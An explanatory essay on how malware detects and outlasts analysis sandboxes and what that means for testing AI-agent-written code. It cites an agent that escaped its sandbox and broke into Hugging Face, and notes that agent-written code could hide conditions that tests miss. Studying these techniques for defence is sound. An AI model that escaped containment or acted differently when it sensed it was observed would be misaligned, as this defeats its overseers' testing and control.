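# What malware sandbox evasion teaches about running agent-written code safely

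## What does a clean sandbox run show?

Malware is software written to harm the people whose computers it runs on, for instance by stealing their data or locking their files for ransom. To find out what a piece of malware does, analysts often run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can do little harm while they record its actions. For about two decades, some malware writers have responded with programs that behave well in a sandbox and do their damage elsewhere, which analysts call sandbox evasion.

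Developers now also widely use sandboxes to test code written by AI coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. These agents produce a great deal of software with little human editing, and the test results help developers decide whether to give it real data, credentials or users. Past malware is relevant to that decision because it shows how a program can pass a test run and then do something else. Code can also do this by accident, if it depends on some feature of the machine where its developers tested it.

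### Reading a program and running it

Static analysis means examining a program's code without running it. Dynamic analysis means running the program and recording its behaviour, such as the requests it makes to the operating system. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues, 2018) traces how analysts came to depend on dynamic analysis. At first they mostly read code, using tools that translate machine code into something a person can follow. Malware writers then took up obfuscation, which makes code hard to read without changing what it does, and packers, which keep a program compressed or encrypted until it runs. Running the program gets around much of this, because a packed program has to unpack itself before it can act.

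A person can do dynamic analysis by hand, using a debugger to step through the program and pause it at points of interest. That takes time, and security vendors receive a growing number of new samples every day, so they turned to automated sandboxes, which run each sample and produce a report without a human present. Afianian and colleagues observe that these sandboxes have since become the core of automated detection as well, so the run that produces the report also helps classify the file as malicious or harmless.

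People interpret an uneventful run differently depending on their role. An analyst who already knows that a file is malicious will be suspicious if nothing happens, and will run it again under other conditions. An automated detector that only looks for bad behaviour will pass the file. Developers who run agent-written code are usually in the detector's position. They hope for an uneventful run, and few look further when they get one.

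### Containment and observation

Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* defines a sandbox as a "constrained execution environment". In the version Wiesen built for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every process that the command starts inherits them. This is containment, the job of limiting what a program can affect. A sandbox's other job is observation, which means learning what a program does during a run and judging the program by that behavior.

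Containment and observation fail in different ways. A failure of containment is an escape, in which a program reaches beyond the limits of its sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites a case in which an autonomous agent system at OpenAI exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A failure of observation is an evasion, in which a program hides some of its behaviour during analysis. The program stays within the sandbox's limits and sets off no alarm, but the record of the run is misleading.

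Strong containment is therefore little evidence of good observation, and can even reduce its quality. Cutting off the network stops a program from sending data out, but it also stops the program from receiving whatever would have led it to act, so the log contains only a failed connection. Malware authors exploit such differences between a sandbox and a real machine through fingerprinting, which means reading features of the environment to infer what kind of machine the program is on. Analysts call a sandbox more transparent the fewer of these clues it exposes. Removing files and valuable credentials improves containment, but it also makes the sandbox less like the real machine, which it should resemble as closely as possible for good observation.

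*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) points out that the word "sandbox" has another meaning in AI research. It can refer to a simulation in which a language model makes up the outputs of the tools an agent calls. No untrusted program runs in such a simulation, so the question of escape from a machine does not arise.

### What one run samples

A program's behaviour depends on its input and its environment, which is everything else it can read, including hardware, clock, files, settings and network. B(x, e) denotes what the program does with input x in environment e. A sandbox run shows B(x₀, e₀), the behaviour for one pair. After release, the program encounters many pairs, most of them untested, and calling it safe is a claim about all of them.

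We can infer what a program will do on a real machine from what it did in a sandbox if it involves no randomness and reads the same values in the same order on both. The two machines can differ in thousands of other ways, as long as the program never reads the values that differ. A difference in a single value that it does read can be enough to break the inference. Suppose a clean-up script empties a folder named in a settings file, and uses an empty scratch folder if the file is missing. The script deletes nothing of value in a sandbox without the file, but it deletes customer records on a server where the setting points to them.

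A clean sandbox run is evidence that a program is safe only to the extent that the release environment resembles the sandbox in everything the program reads. Repeating the run helps little, because a hundred runs in one sandbox all test nearly the same environment. Similarly, a test suite with a thousand cases commonly changes only the input. Testing every possible environment is infeasible for any sizable program, because ten settings with two values each already give 1,024 combinations.

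Who chose the condition also matters. Whether tests trigger a programmer's honest mistake is partly luck, and a wider range of tests improves the odds. A malware author picks the condition so that the analyst's tests will miss it. The same number of clean runs is then much weaker evidence, because the hidden behaviour is no longer independent of the tests. Agent-written code can contain either an honest mistake or a deliberately hidden condition, so its origin deserves as much attention as its test results.

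### How agent-written code runs in 2026

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) divides a coding agent into a model and a harness, and compares the source code of eleven such systems. The model proposes an action, and the harness, an ordinary program on the developer's machine or a server, carries it out. The systems' safety controls vary widely. Mini-SWE-Agent is a research system of about 100 lines, and its only controls are limits on cost and the number of steps. Codex combines policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox for each of three operating systems.

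Most differences between sandboxes concern the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. A program that can reach a flaw in the kernel may be able to take over the machine. The table lists the main arrangements, roughly in order of increasing separation.

| Arrangement | What separates the program from the host machine | Examples |
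| --- | --- | --- |
| No isolation | Nothing beyond the permissions of the user who started it | Claude Code with its sandbox off; Codex in full-access mode |
| Operating-system limits | Rules in the host's kernel on which files and network addresses a process can reach | Codex by default; Claude Code's optional sandbox |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network, on the host's own kernel | Docker containers |
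| User-space kernel | A program that handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own to the host | gVisor |
| Small virtual machine | A separate kernel on virtual hardware | Firecracker; Docker Sandboxes |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how much of the host five products leave exposed, running each with default settings on the same Linux server. Under a trivial workload, the container runtime made 57 different kinds of system call to the host, gVisor made 33, and the three virtual-machine products made between 5 and 22. The ranking changed when they counted how many of fourteen kernel features used in past attacks a program inside could reach. A program could reach five in gVisor, seven in E2B (a virtual-machine product built on Firecracker), eleven in the container, and eleven and twelve in the other two virtual-machine products. They caution that a reachable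 feature is not necessarily exploitable, and the result depends partly on which kernel runs inside. Even so, knowing that a product uses a virtual machine is not enough to tell how well it contains a program. Both tests measure only containment, so they don't show how well a run inside predicts a run outside.

Codex turns on its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, and network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Commands can write within the project folder and, as Wiesen notes, read files almost anywhere. This protects the developer's files from damage but lets a program read much of its environment. When Wiesen joined the team in September 2025, Windows users had no such sandbox. They could either approve nearly every command by hand or let Codex run everything without restriction.

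As of October 2026, the sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code is off until the user enables it. The default protection is permission prompts, which ask the user before many actions. Prompts control whether a command runs, while a sandbox limits what a running command can reach. When enabled, the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's own file tools or several kinds of helper program. On native Windows, or wherever the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore recommends a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper around the whole process for sessions that skip the prompts.

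Many developers appear to run coding agents without a sandbox. In Prasakis's survey of 68 coding-agent users, 26 (38%) currently ran an agent in a sandbox, 7 had done so in the past and 35 (51%) never had. Of those who never had, 60% had not considered it. Current and former users complained most about networking and about having to set up their tools again. These figures are only a rough signal. Prasakis, who was developing a sandbox, recruited respondents through personal contacts, a startup community and university forums, and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, which probably raises the share of sandbox users.

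### When the code leaves the sandbox

A malware sample normally never leaves the analyst's sandbox, whereas agent-written code that passes its checks is released for real use. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that agent-generated code can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment. In a good sandbox that is very little, but on release the code gets access to real files, credentials and networks. The containment of the test ends, and all that remains of the test is the judgement someone formed by watching the run. Operators can still restrict the program after release, but they have to grant whatever access its work requires, and harmful behaviour can use the same access.

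Developers often release code from a sandbox without deciding to. Anthropic warns that an agent in a sandbox with a writable project folder can still change the code in that folder. The agent may edit a build script, and an hour later the developer may run the script from an ordinary terminal with full permissions. The agent never escapes the sandbox, so better protection against escape would not prevent this.

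### A million lines in eleven days

Agents produce too much code for people to read all of it carefully. Careful reading could otherwise reveal the branches that a test run never took, since agents generally produce source code rather than the packed machine code that drove malware analysts to dynamic analysis.

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised a port of its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5. About 64 instances of the model worked at a time, peaking at about 1,300 lines a minute, and finished the port in 11 days. The change added 1,009,272 lines. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read it once.

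Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original but did not rely on that. Other instances of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the change, and were told to assume it was wrong. The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which did not depend on the implementation language. On Linux it had more than 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Before merging the port, Sumner confirmed that every test passed on all six platforms and that none had been skipped.

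Sumner nevertheless counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and failed after it, all since fixed. Two of them roughly match the two halves of the pair that a test run samples. The first came from a line that checked a condition and, in the same expression, registered a file for live reloading. In Zig the whole line runs in every build, but in the Rust version the compiler removed it from release builds, the ones that users receive, and a feature of the development server broke in certain projects. "Debug builds worked," Sumner writes. Strictly speaking, a debug build and a release build are two programs from one source, so a clean run of the debug build did not test the release build.

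The second regression depended on input. A placeholder value lowered Bun's limit on stored long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit, and Bun crashed on them.

These were ordinary translation mistakes, and nothing suggests that the model was hiding anything. By Sumner's account, 19 regressions is also a small number, given that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. But the code reached users quickly. Claude Code has included the Rust port since 17 June 2026, and Willison (2026) found traces of it in the installed program and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. The test suite had covered six platforms, but each of those devices is a separate environment.

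After the merge, Bun's developers added continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to look for failures. It has run Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret source files and settings, 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes. That is a far larger sample of inputs than any test suite provides. Fuzzing reveals much less about how the code behaves on different machines, because the machine stays largely the same from run to run.

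## How does malware recognise that it is being analysed?

Malware most often tells an analyst's machine from a victim's by fingerprinting it, according to Afianian and colleagues, and exits, crashes or does something harmless if the results point to a sandbox. MITRE, an American non-profit, describes this behaviour under *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The entry divides the checks into those that examine the system, those that look for a user and those that use time. Most of the features these checks look for are side effects of running unknown programs safely and in large numbers.

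### What gives a sandbox away

Most sandboxes run each sample in a virtual machine. One server can hold many virtual machines, and the operator can return each one to a snapshot, a saved copy of its state, after every run. But virtual hardware differs visibly from physical hardware, partly because its makers give it their own drivers and identifiers. *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues, 2010) reports that the settings database of a typical Windows installation on one popular virtual machine product contained the product's name more than 300 times. The combination of parts can also be odd. *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, 2007) describes virtual machines that paired two AMD processors with an Intel motherboard from the 1990s. Operating systems ran on them without trouble, so the makers had little reason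 to change the design.

Operators who run many samples at once tend to give each virtual machine unusually little memory or disk space, as Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues (2017) point out in *Spotless Sandboxes*.

A sandbox also looks much the same from one run to the next. In *SandPrint*, Yokoyama, Ishii and colleagues sent 20 public malware-analysis services a program that measured its surroundings. Over two weeks in January 2016, eleven of the services ran it and returned 2,666 reports, which came from only 76 sandboxes. Operators typically install and configure an operating system once and start every run from the same snapshot, so the same details recur. The sandboxes also had enough in common with each other for a classifier to tell them from ordinary computers. The classifier also recognised the sandboxes inside security appliances from three vendors, although it had been trained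 only on the public services.

Debuggers leave traces because they were designed for legitimate software, which has no reason to hide from them. To pause a program or step through it, a debugger must change the program's memory or the processor's state, and the program may be able to read that change. Instrumentation, which is code that records what a program does, has the same weakness when it runs inside the system it observes. Afianian and colleagues add that developers of ordinary software also use anti-debugging checks to protect their products, so finding one does not prove that a program is malicious.

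Supervision also slows a program down. An emulator, which imitates a processor in software, needs many real instructions to carry out one imitated instruction, and a recording tool interrupts the program to record each event. Some sandboxes deliberately speed up the clock to get past malware that waits. MITRE warns that a program can detect this too, by checking whether the clock has advanced by the expected amount.

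Some malware looks for signs of a human user, which an automated sandbox lacks. MITRE lists malware that watches for mouse movement or does nothing until someone clicks. Malware can also detect the network restrictions that operators need for containment. It may find that it cannot reach the internet, or that it gets wrong answers. Some sandboxes, for example, return an address for every website name a program looks up, including names that do not exist.

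Removing any of these features has a drawback. Giving each sandbox more memory means the same server can analyse fewer samples a day, and malware in a sandbox with an open network may attack other people's computers.

### Scrubbing, faking and physical machines

Defenders began by scrubbing, which means removing or renaming the traces that known malware looked for. Where they could not remove a trace, they had the sandbox intercept the program's query and return what an ordinary computer would. Operators also generated mouse movements and simulated more realistic networks. Kondracki, Amin Azad and colleagues (2022) describe similar efforts for mobile phones, where sandbox operators patch the properties that reveal an analysis system.

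Both methods depend on knowing what to hide. Afianian and colleagues consider such defences inadequate because a new fingerprinting technique defeats them until someone discovers it. The defences also take a lot of resources to run. *Reducing Malware Analysis Overhead with Coverings* (2021) proposes a compromise that needs fewer. Since no sample checks for everything, its system picks a small set of sandbox configurations that together hide the traces a sample is most likely to look for. This makes better use of limited resources, but a sample with an unusual check can still evade analysis.

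As the obvious traces disappeared, malware authors turned to subtler ones, such as small errors in how emulators execute instructions and differences in timing. Some defenders then moved to physical machines, which analysts call bare metal, because these have no virtual hardware to detect and no emulation errors. But the operator needs a whole computer for each running sample and still has to restore it to a clean state afterwards.

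Defenders can also watch for the checks themselves. MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion via System Checks across Windows, Linux, macOS* (2025) treats a rapid series of system queries, including processor count and amount of memory, as a sign that a program is checking for a virtual machine. This works best on malware that doesn't spread its queries out, since ordinary programs read much of the same information when they start and slower queries look more like theirs. The signal is weaker still for agent-written code, because a program usually reads the processor count to decide how much work to do in parallel.

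### Signs of use

Scrubbing, faking and physical machines all make a sandbox look like a real computer. Miramirkhani and colleagues asked whether it also looked used. Ordinary use fills a computer's logs and caches and leaves behind temporary files and old software. They call these traces wear and tear. A sandbox has little of it because the operator discards all changes after each sample and returns to an almost new system. Operators reset physical machines in the same way, so moving off virtual hardware does not help.

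They wrote a program that counted such traces without collecting anything that would reveal private information, and ran it on 270 users' computers in 35 countries. Most of the users were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They also submitted the program to public analysis services and obtained 98 sets of measurements from 16 sources. One source was unplanned: a search engine's crawler found the download page and ran the program in its own sandboxes. A third set of measurements came from 22 fresh installations of Windows.

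Miramirkhani and colleagues used part of this data to train decision trees, which classify a machine by a short series of yes-or-no questions. They tested the trees on 49 sandbox measurements and 49 users' computers that were not in the training data. The trees classified 91 of the 98 correctly (92.86%), misclassifying two sandboxes as real computers and five real computers as sandboxes. The researchers had weighted the training to favour the second kind of error, assuming that a malware author would rather miss a victim than have the malware run in front of an analyst.

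An operator who fakes a handful of the most revealing traces would gain very little. The researchers repeatedly removed the most useful measurement and trained new trees on the rest. Accuracy was still above 90% after they had removed 20 of the 33 measurements, and the method failed only when they removed the thirtieth.

The accuracy is not certain enough to justify two decimal places. Of the 98 sandbox measurements, 50 came from the search engine's crawler, and the researchers split the measurements at random between training and testing. The training data therefore almost certainly included close relatives of many of the sandboxes in the test, and the trees might do worse on a sandbox from an unfamiliar operator. The data are also about ten years old. Still, the sandboxes were recognisable because operators reset the machine after each sample, a practice they cannot easily give up.

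The study suggests two ways to age a sandbox. An operator can copy a real user's computer, but would have to remove that person's private information without removing the signs of use, and the copy gradually goes out of date. Alternatively, the operator can set a new system's clock to earlier dates while a script installs programs and browses websites. Miramirkhani and colleagues tested neither method and questioned how realistic the results of the second would be.

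The researchers built a statistical model that estimated a computer's age from its wear. Its mean squared error was 0.749 on users' computers and 4.45 on sandboxes, whose wear was usually too light for the age they reported. Adding random amounts of wear to each trace would probably not fix the mismatch, because the amounts have to be consistent with each other and with the reported age.

### Traces of AI software

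AI tools leave settings, downloaded files and supporting software on the computers where people install them, and sandboxes may lack these traces. In July 2026, Sui, Noureddine and colleagues published *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, which tests whether malware could use the traces to recognise a real machine. They collected possible traces from 284 open-source AI projects and built two sets of checks, one covering 450 traces and the other about 4,150. They ran both sets on seven sandbox platforms and on three reference computers with AI software installed.

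Twelve traces appeared on the reference hosts, which were real computers, but in none of the sandboxes. By contrast, 269 older checks for virtual machines were almost useless. Between 1.9% and 7.6% of them were positive in the sandboxes, compared with an average of 9.1% on the reference hosts. The rate was higher on the reference hosts largely because Windows 11 now turns on some virtual-machine features by default.

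To confirm that AI software caused the difference, Sui and colleagues started with a clean computer and added tools and packages in 214 steps. The share of the large set of checks that found a trace rose from 0.6% to 17.8%, while the result of the older checks stayed between 5.1% and 5.5%. Of the 735 traces at the end, 719 were software packages, many of them installed automatically because other packages needed them.

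The researchers then tried to fake the traces on a clean machine. When they faked everything that was missing, 39.6% of the checks in the large set found a trace, more than twice the share on the machine with real installations. A sandbox that imitates every AI tool at once may therefore stand out for having too many traces. Simple checks of whether the contents made sense also exposed four of the five traces tested as fake. The fifth was real, left over from the earlier installation experiment, so it isn't evidence that faking works.

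Sui and colleagues conclude that defenders need much more effort to make convincing fakes than attackers need to detect bad ones. That is plausible, since AI tools change quickly and somebody would have to keep the sandbox up to date. But the most elaborate fakes in the study took only about three minutes to set up, and the researchers did not measure the effort needed to maintain real AI software in a sandbox.

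The method would also make malware miss many victims. These checks would classify a computer with no AI software as a sandbox, and many people still have such computers. Three reference hosts with identical hardware cannot show how common the twelve traces are among real users. Sui and colleagues do not claim that any malware uses these checks. The checks would make most sense for an attacker targeting software developers, whose machines are likely to have AI software.

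### Five requirements for an invisible analyser

Each of these defences responds to particular traces. Dinaburg, Royal and colleagues (2008) instead asked in *Ether* what requirements an analysis system would have to meet to be undetectable by any program.

Let E be an environment and A the same environment with an analyser added. T(P, E) is the trace of program P in E, meaning the sequence of its instructions that the processor executes. The analyser is transparent if T(P, E) = T(P, A) for every program P. A program able to detect the analyser could choose its next instruction accordingly, which would change its trace. So if no program's trace changes, no program can be acting on the analyser's presence. Dinaburg and colleagues derive five requirements from this definition, which Balzarotti and colleagues later applied to their own sandbox, Anubis.

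| Requirement | What it means | How hard it is to meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher privilege | The analyser has more control over the machine than the malware can gain | Emulators and virtual machines meet it |
| No side effects open to the program | The analyser can intercept every attempt to read a change that it has made | Emulators meet it; ordinary virtual machines do so only in part |
| Identical instructions | Each instruction has the same effect as on a real processor | Very hard for an emulator |
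| Identical handling of exceptions | System calls and errors give the program the same results as without the analyser | Possible in principle, but difficult in practice |
| Identical time | Every clock gives the reading it would have given without the analyser | Out of reach once the program can use a network |

No one can be certain that an emulator meets the third requirement, because proving that it imitates a processor perfectly would mean proving that every possible program behaves the same on both. This is a version of an undecidable problem, one that no procedure can solve in all cases. Ether avoids the problem by running the malware's instructions on the real processor and using the processor's built-in support for virtual machines to take control when necessary.

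This worked well against the malware tools of the time. Dinaburg and colleagues wrote a harmless test program and disguised it with popular packers, some of which check for analysis systems. Ether recorded the behaviour of every version. Anubis missed three versions, and Norman, a commercial sandbox, missed two.

The remaining difficulty was hiding the delay that analysis causes. If a step takes Δ_E without the analyser and Δ_A with it, Ether has to subtract Δ_A − Δ_E from every clock reading it gives the program. It can measure Δ_A but not Δ_E, because the step did not run without the analyser. When the analyser only adds work to what the system would have done anyway, Ether can time the extra work and subtract that, but when the analyser replaces part of the system's work, Ether can only estimate the difference.

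Even a perfect correction applies only to clocks that the analyser controls. Suppose a task normally takes one second but takes three under analysis. Ether can make the computer's own clock show one second, but a clock on a server elsewhere will show three. Malware can use any regular communication with the outside as a clock, including the intervals between ordinary network messages. To prevent this, an analyser would have to find every hidden channel that might carry timing information, which Dinaburg and colleagues describe as another undecidable problem. Disconnecting the network would remove the outside clocks, but malware also checks for a missing network as a sign of analysis.

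Transparency also slows analysis. Recording system calls with Ether reduced the speed of one text-editing benchmark by 72%, though some other tasks slowed by less than 2%. Ether's most detailed mode, which stops after every instruction, was too slow for real-time use. Anubis was receiving several thousand samples a day when Balzarotti and colleagues wrote, and its two servers could not keep up even without the extra load. The researchers therefore gave up on making Anubis invisible and looked for samples that behaved differently there than on an ordinary machine, so that only those would need slower analysis.

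The definition compares an environment with and without an analyser, but does not cover whether the environment resembles a victim's computer. Ether hides itself but does not try to hide the virtual machine it runs in. Without looking for an analyser, a program on a newly installed system could still conclude from the lack of signs of past use that nobody uses the machine.

### The case against trying

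Garfinkel and colleagues argued in 2007 that hiding a virtual machine from a program designed to detect it was impractical. Makers of virtual machines want existing software to run correctly and fast, so they depart from real hardware where the difference will not affect most software. Virtual machines also share memory and processor caches with the software that manages them, so some of the expected capacity is missing. Some operations are much slower than on real hardware while others are faster, so a single adjustment to the clock cannot correct them all.

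Analysts could simulate every part of the computer down to the individual processor cycle. By one estimate, this makes a program run about 25,000 times slower, so one second of work would take almost seven hours. Malware could also detect the simulation more easily by checking clocks on the network, because the more time the simulator spends getting the local clocks right, the further they fall behind the network's. Even if analysts accepted the delay, malware could avoid very slow machines, since few of them would be worth attacking.

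More encouragingly, they also expected companies to move much of their own computing onto virtual machines. Malware that refused to run there would then miss many valuable targets, and defenders would no longer need to hide their virtual machines. Dinaburg and colleagues made the same prediction, and it has held up well. In 2017, Miramirkhani and colleagues reported that fewer samples were relying on virtual-machine detection, and the older checks in the 2026 study could no longer distinguish sandboxes from real computers.

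Malware authors, however, could use any reliable difference between analysts and victims, not just virtual machines, and when one difference disappeared they could look for another. Removing the traces of a sandbox is a large task but is limited by what the sandbox contains, while the list of things that a real computer might contain keeps growing, as the AI study illustrates.

### Any stable difference will do

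The same reasoning applies to tests of agent-written code. If a feature of the environment has one value in every test and another after release, a branch that requires the second value will never run in a test. This can happen even if the feature has nothing to do with virtual machines or security and nobody intended the branch to recognise tests.

A coding agent can also learn what its test environment looks like more easily than a malware author can. Yokoyama and colleagues had to send a measuring program to other people's sandboxes and wait for reports. An agent often works inside the environment where its code will be tested, and can read the settings there as part of its normal work.

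Developers have an advantage over malware analysts because they usually know where their code will run, while analysts must imitate the computers of unknown victims. If the release server uses a particular virtual machine image, the development team can test on the same image with the same memory and software, so those features no longer distinguish the test from the release. If the code could run in several environments, the team can vary features such as the date or the amount of memory between runs, so that no single value always identifies a test.

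Some differences have to remain to keep the test safe, such as a blocked network and the absence of real credentials and customer data.

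## How does malware outlast the analysis?

A program also runs for less time in testing than in later use. An automated sandbox runs each sample for only a few minutes so that it can analyze more samples a day. Malware can look harmless by doing nothing suspicious in those minutes, without checking anything about the machine.

The simplest way for malware to delay is to sleep, by asking the operating system to pause the program for a set period. Stalling fills the time with pointless work that takes a moment on a victim's computer but hours under analysis. A delayed trigger holds back some behaviour until a certain time or event, such as a particular date.

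Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021), in *Does Every Second Count?*, measured how long malware has to wait to outlast the analysis. They submitted a harmless program to public analysis services, including VirusTotal, which passes files on to many security companies. The program contacted the researchers' server every ten seconds. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it, and no run lasted longer than about four minutes.

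### Skipping a sleep

A sandbox can defeat a plain sleep by ending it at once and moving the system clock forward by the requested time. Only four of the 32 sandboxes shortened sleeps, but the others probably miss little by letting them run in full. In a larger experiment, Küchler and colleagues found that 14% of malicious samples slept at least once, but only 3.1% slept for more than three minutes in total. They estimate that a sandbox that doesn't skip sleeps will miss the behaviour of two or three samples in a hundred. Sleeping is also weak evidence that a program is malicious, since 6% of the harmless programs did it.

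Skipping a sleep can itself reveal the sandbox. A program can usually read the time from more than one source, and if the sandbox moves one clock but not another, they disagree as they never would on a real machine. MITRE lists malware that takes the time from three sources before and after a sleep and stops if the results point to a sandbox. The operator can avoid this by simulating every clock in the sandbox consistently, but can't control clocks elsewhere on the network, as Dinaburg and colleagues found with Ether.

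Speeding up time can also change how a program behaves even if the program isn't checking for it. Afianian and colleagues describe malware that waited a fixed period for user activity. It stayed inactive in sandboxes that sped up time, presumably because the period ended before the sandbox simulated any.

McAfee's *Evolution of Malware Sandbox Evasion Tactics* describes how malware authors responded when sandboxes began to skip sleeps. They first added checks for accelerated time. Later they delayed their programs by making huge numbers of useless requests to the operating system, which some sandboxes could not handle, and then by running loops that made no requests.

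### Slow only under analysis

*The Power of Procrastination* (Kolbitsch, Kirda and Kruegel, 2011) defines stalling code by two properties. It runs much more slowly in the sandbox than on a real machine, even allowing for how much the sandbox slows ordinary programs, and it takes up a significant part of the analysis time.

Kolbitsch and colleagues' main example is a Trojan submitted in February 2010 to Anubis, the sandbox that Balzarotti and colleagues had given up on making invisible. The Trojan runs a loop 15 million times. In each pass, it asks the operating system how long the computer has been running, ignores the answer and asks again. The loop takes milliseconds on a real processor, because the program can read the answer directly from memory. Anubis made a record before and after each request, so the loop would have triggered 60 million logging operations. They estimate that these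 would have taken about ten hours, or roughly 0.6 milliseconds each. The delay came from the logging, since without it the emulator underneath Anubis ran the loop almost as fast as a real machine.

Anubis could have stopped recording that one request, but other samples stalled with requests that analysts need to see, such as writing to a file. Stalling code can also rely on instructions that are slow to emulate. Test programs that made heavy use of slow operations ran up to 45 times slower in the emulator, while ordinary programs ran less than ten times slower on average.

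A malware author could make the program wait for hours on every computer, but Kolbitsch and colleagues explain that the longer malware runs on a victim's computer before acting, the more likely it is that antivirus software, an attentive user or a restart will stop it. Stalling code avoids most of that risk because the victim's computer gets through it in seconds.

### Why an invisible sandbox does not help

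Even a sandbox that met all of Ether's requirements could miss what a stalling program does. The program runs the same loop on every machine and then does its damage, but the analyst stops recording before the loop ends. Correcting the clocks inside the sandbox doesn't help, because the time limit runs on the analyst's clock.

A delayed trigger gets past even a sandbox that malware can't detect. Malware set to activate on a date next month does nothing today, either in the sandbox or on a victim's computer. Even if the two machines were identical, today's run would be misleading because it tests the malware's behavior only on today's date.

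Methods that look for checks on the environment also fail against stalling code, because there is no check to find. Kruegel argues in *Full System Emulation* that only a sandbox that observes every instruction can recognise stalling code. Kruegel was writing for Lastline, a company whose sandbox worked that way. A sandbox does need to observe every instruction to locate the stalling loop, but it can detect from system calls alone that a program is making no progress. The system that Kruegel built with Kolbitsch and Kirda starts with this kind of detection.

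### HASTEN

That system, HASTEN, extends Anubis. It starts in monitoring mode, where every few seconds it reviews the system calls made by each thread, a part of the program that runs alongside its other parts. A program needs system calls to do almost anything that matters to an analyst, so they are a reasonable measure of progress. HASTEN raises an alarm if a thread makes too few successful calls, or so many successful or failed ones that it may be trying to overload the logging. It also raises one if the calls are unusually repetitive, as in a loop, or unusually varied, as they might be if someone had added random calls to disguise a loop. Kolbitsch and colleagues set the limits so that none of 5,000 samples that had openly done something malicious would raise an alarm.

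An alarm switches the thread to passive mode. HASTEN records which blocks of code the thread executes, works out how they connect and looks for a loop still in progress. It turns off most of the logging for that loop, so the malware runs faster but is otherwise undisturbed. It still logs the most security-relevant actions, such as starting another process. The reduced logging applies only to blocks that have already run, so if the loop contains a malicious branch that the program hasn't yet taken, full logging resumes as soon as the program takes it.

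Reducing logging doesn't help much when the instructions themselves are slow to emulate. In that case, HASTEN enters active mode and forces the loop to end by finding a check that determines whether the program stays in the loop and reversing the result.

This leaves incorrect values behind. A counter that should have reached 15 million might stand at a few thousand, and the program could crash or, if its author anticipated this, compare the counter with the expected total and quit. HASTEN therefore marks the values it has observed the loop changing, along with anything the program later computes from them. When the program is about to use a marked value in a decision, a memory address or a system call, HASTEN pauses it and extracts only the instructions needed to calculate the correct value. It runs them on a real processor without monitoring, where even a long stalling loop finishes about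 as quickly as it would on a victim's machine. It then inserts the result and lets the program continue.

Kolbitsch and colleagues tested HASTEN on 29,102 samples that Anubis had received between August 2010 and February 2011. All were still running when the standard four-minute analysis ended. The researchers ran each sample twice more in parallel, once with HASTEN and once without, so that a change in an outside server would affect both runs.

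| Result | Samples | Share of all samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised an alarm for lack of progress | 9,826 | 33.8% |
| Also had a loop that HASTEN could identify | 6,237 | 21.4% |
| Also showed new behaviour with HASTEN | 1,552 | 5.3% |
| Also repeated one of two apparently pointless calls thousands of times in a loop | 543 | 1.9% |

The 1,552 figure is a middle estimate. Malware behaves differently from run to run, so the total could be as low as 916 or as high as 3,275, depending on how much of the new behaviour the researchers attribute to chance. In 552 of the 1,552 samples, the new behaviour included network activity, which can lead analysts to an attacker's servers.

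It is harder to say how much of the malware was stalling on purpose. The 543 samples in the last row are the clearest cases. Nearly all the alarms (98.3%) came from too few successful system calls, but a program also makes few successful calls when it is waiting for something or doing a long calculation. Kolbitsch and colleagues point out that decrypting a large file could set off an alarm, and call this accidental stalling. Forcing a loop to end can also go wrong, and 277 of the 2,467 runs that reached active mode ended in an error. Because the researchers left out samples that finished within four minutes, the percentages don't apply to malware in general.

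### Waiting for a date

HASTEN can speed up a program's work, but it cannot make a calendar date arrive sooner. In one case in MITRE ATT&CK's *Delay Execution* (2025), the malware BRICKSTORM waited for a fixed date months ahead before contacting its operators. Attackers have several times hidden a delayed trigger in a product that people trusted. In one such attack, on users of software from the company 3CX, the malware chose a random date one to four weeks ahead. SUNBURST, another example in MITRE's catalogue, stayed dormant for up to two weeks, about 5,000 times as long as a four-minute sandbox run.

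*Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) shows how speeding up a sandbox's clock can fail to trigger malware that acts on a certain date. The Kama Sutra worm deleted files on the third day of every month, but it checked the date only once, 30 minutes after it infected a computer or after the computer restarted. Suppose an analyst infects a machine on 1 January and compresses the following year into an hour. The worm checks the date on 1 January and never checks again, so it deletes no files during the simulated year.

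The worm's behaviour depended on both the calendar date and how long the computer had been running. Speeding up the clock advances both together, so it tests only a few of the possible combinations. Crandall and colleagues add that a busy machine may not keep up with a very fast clock, so the program may not get to run during the short period when its condition is true.

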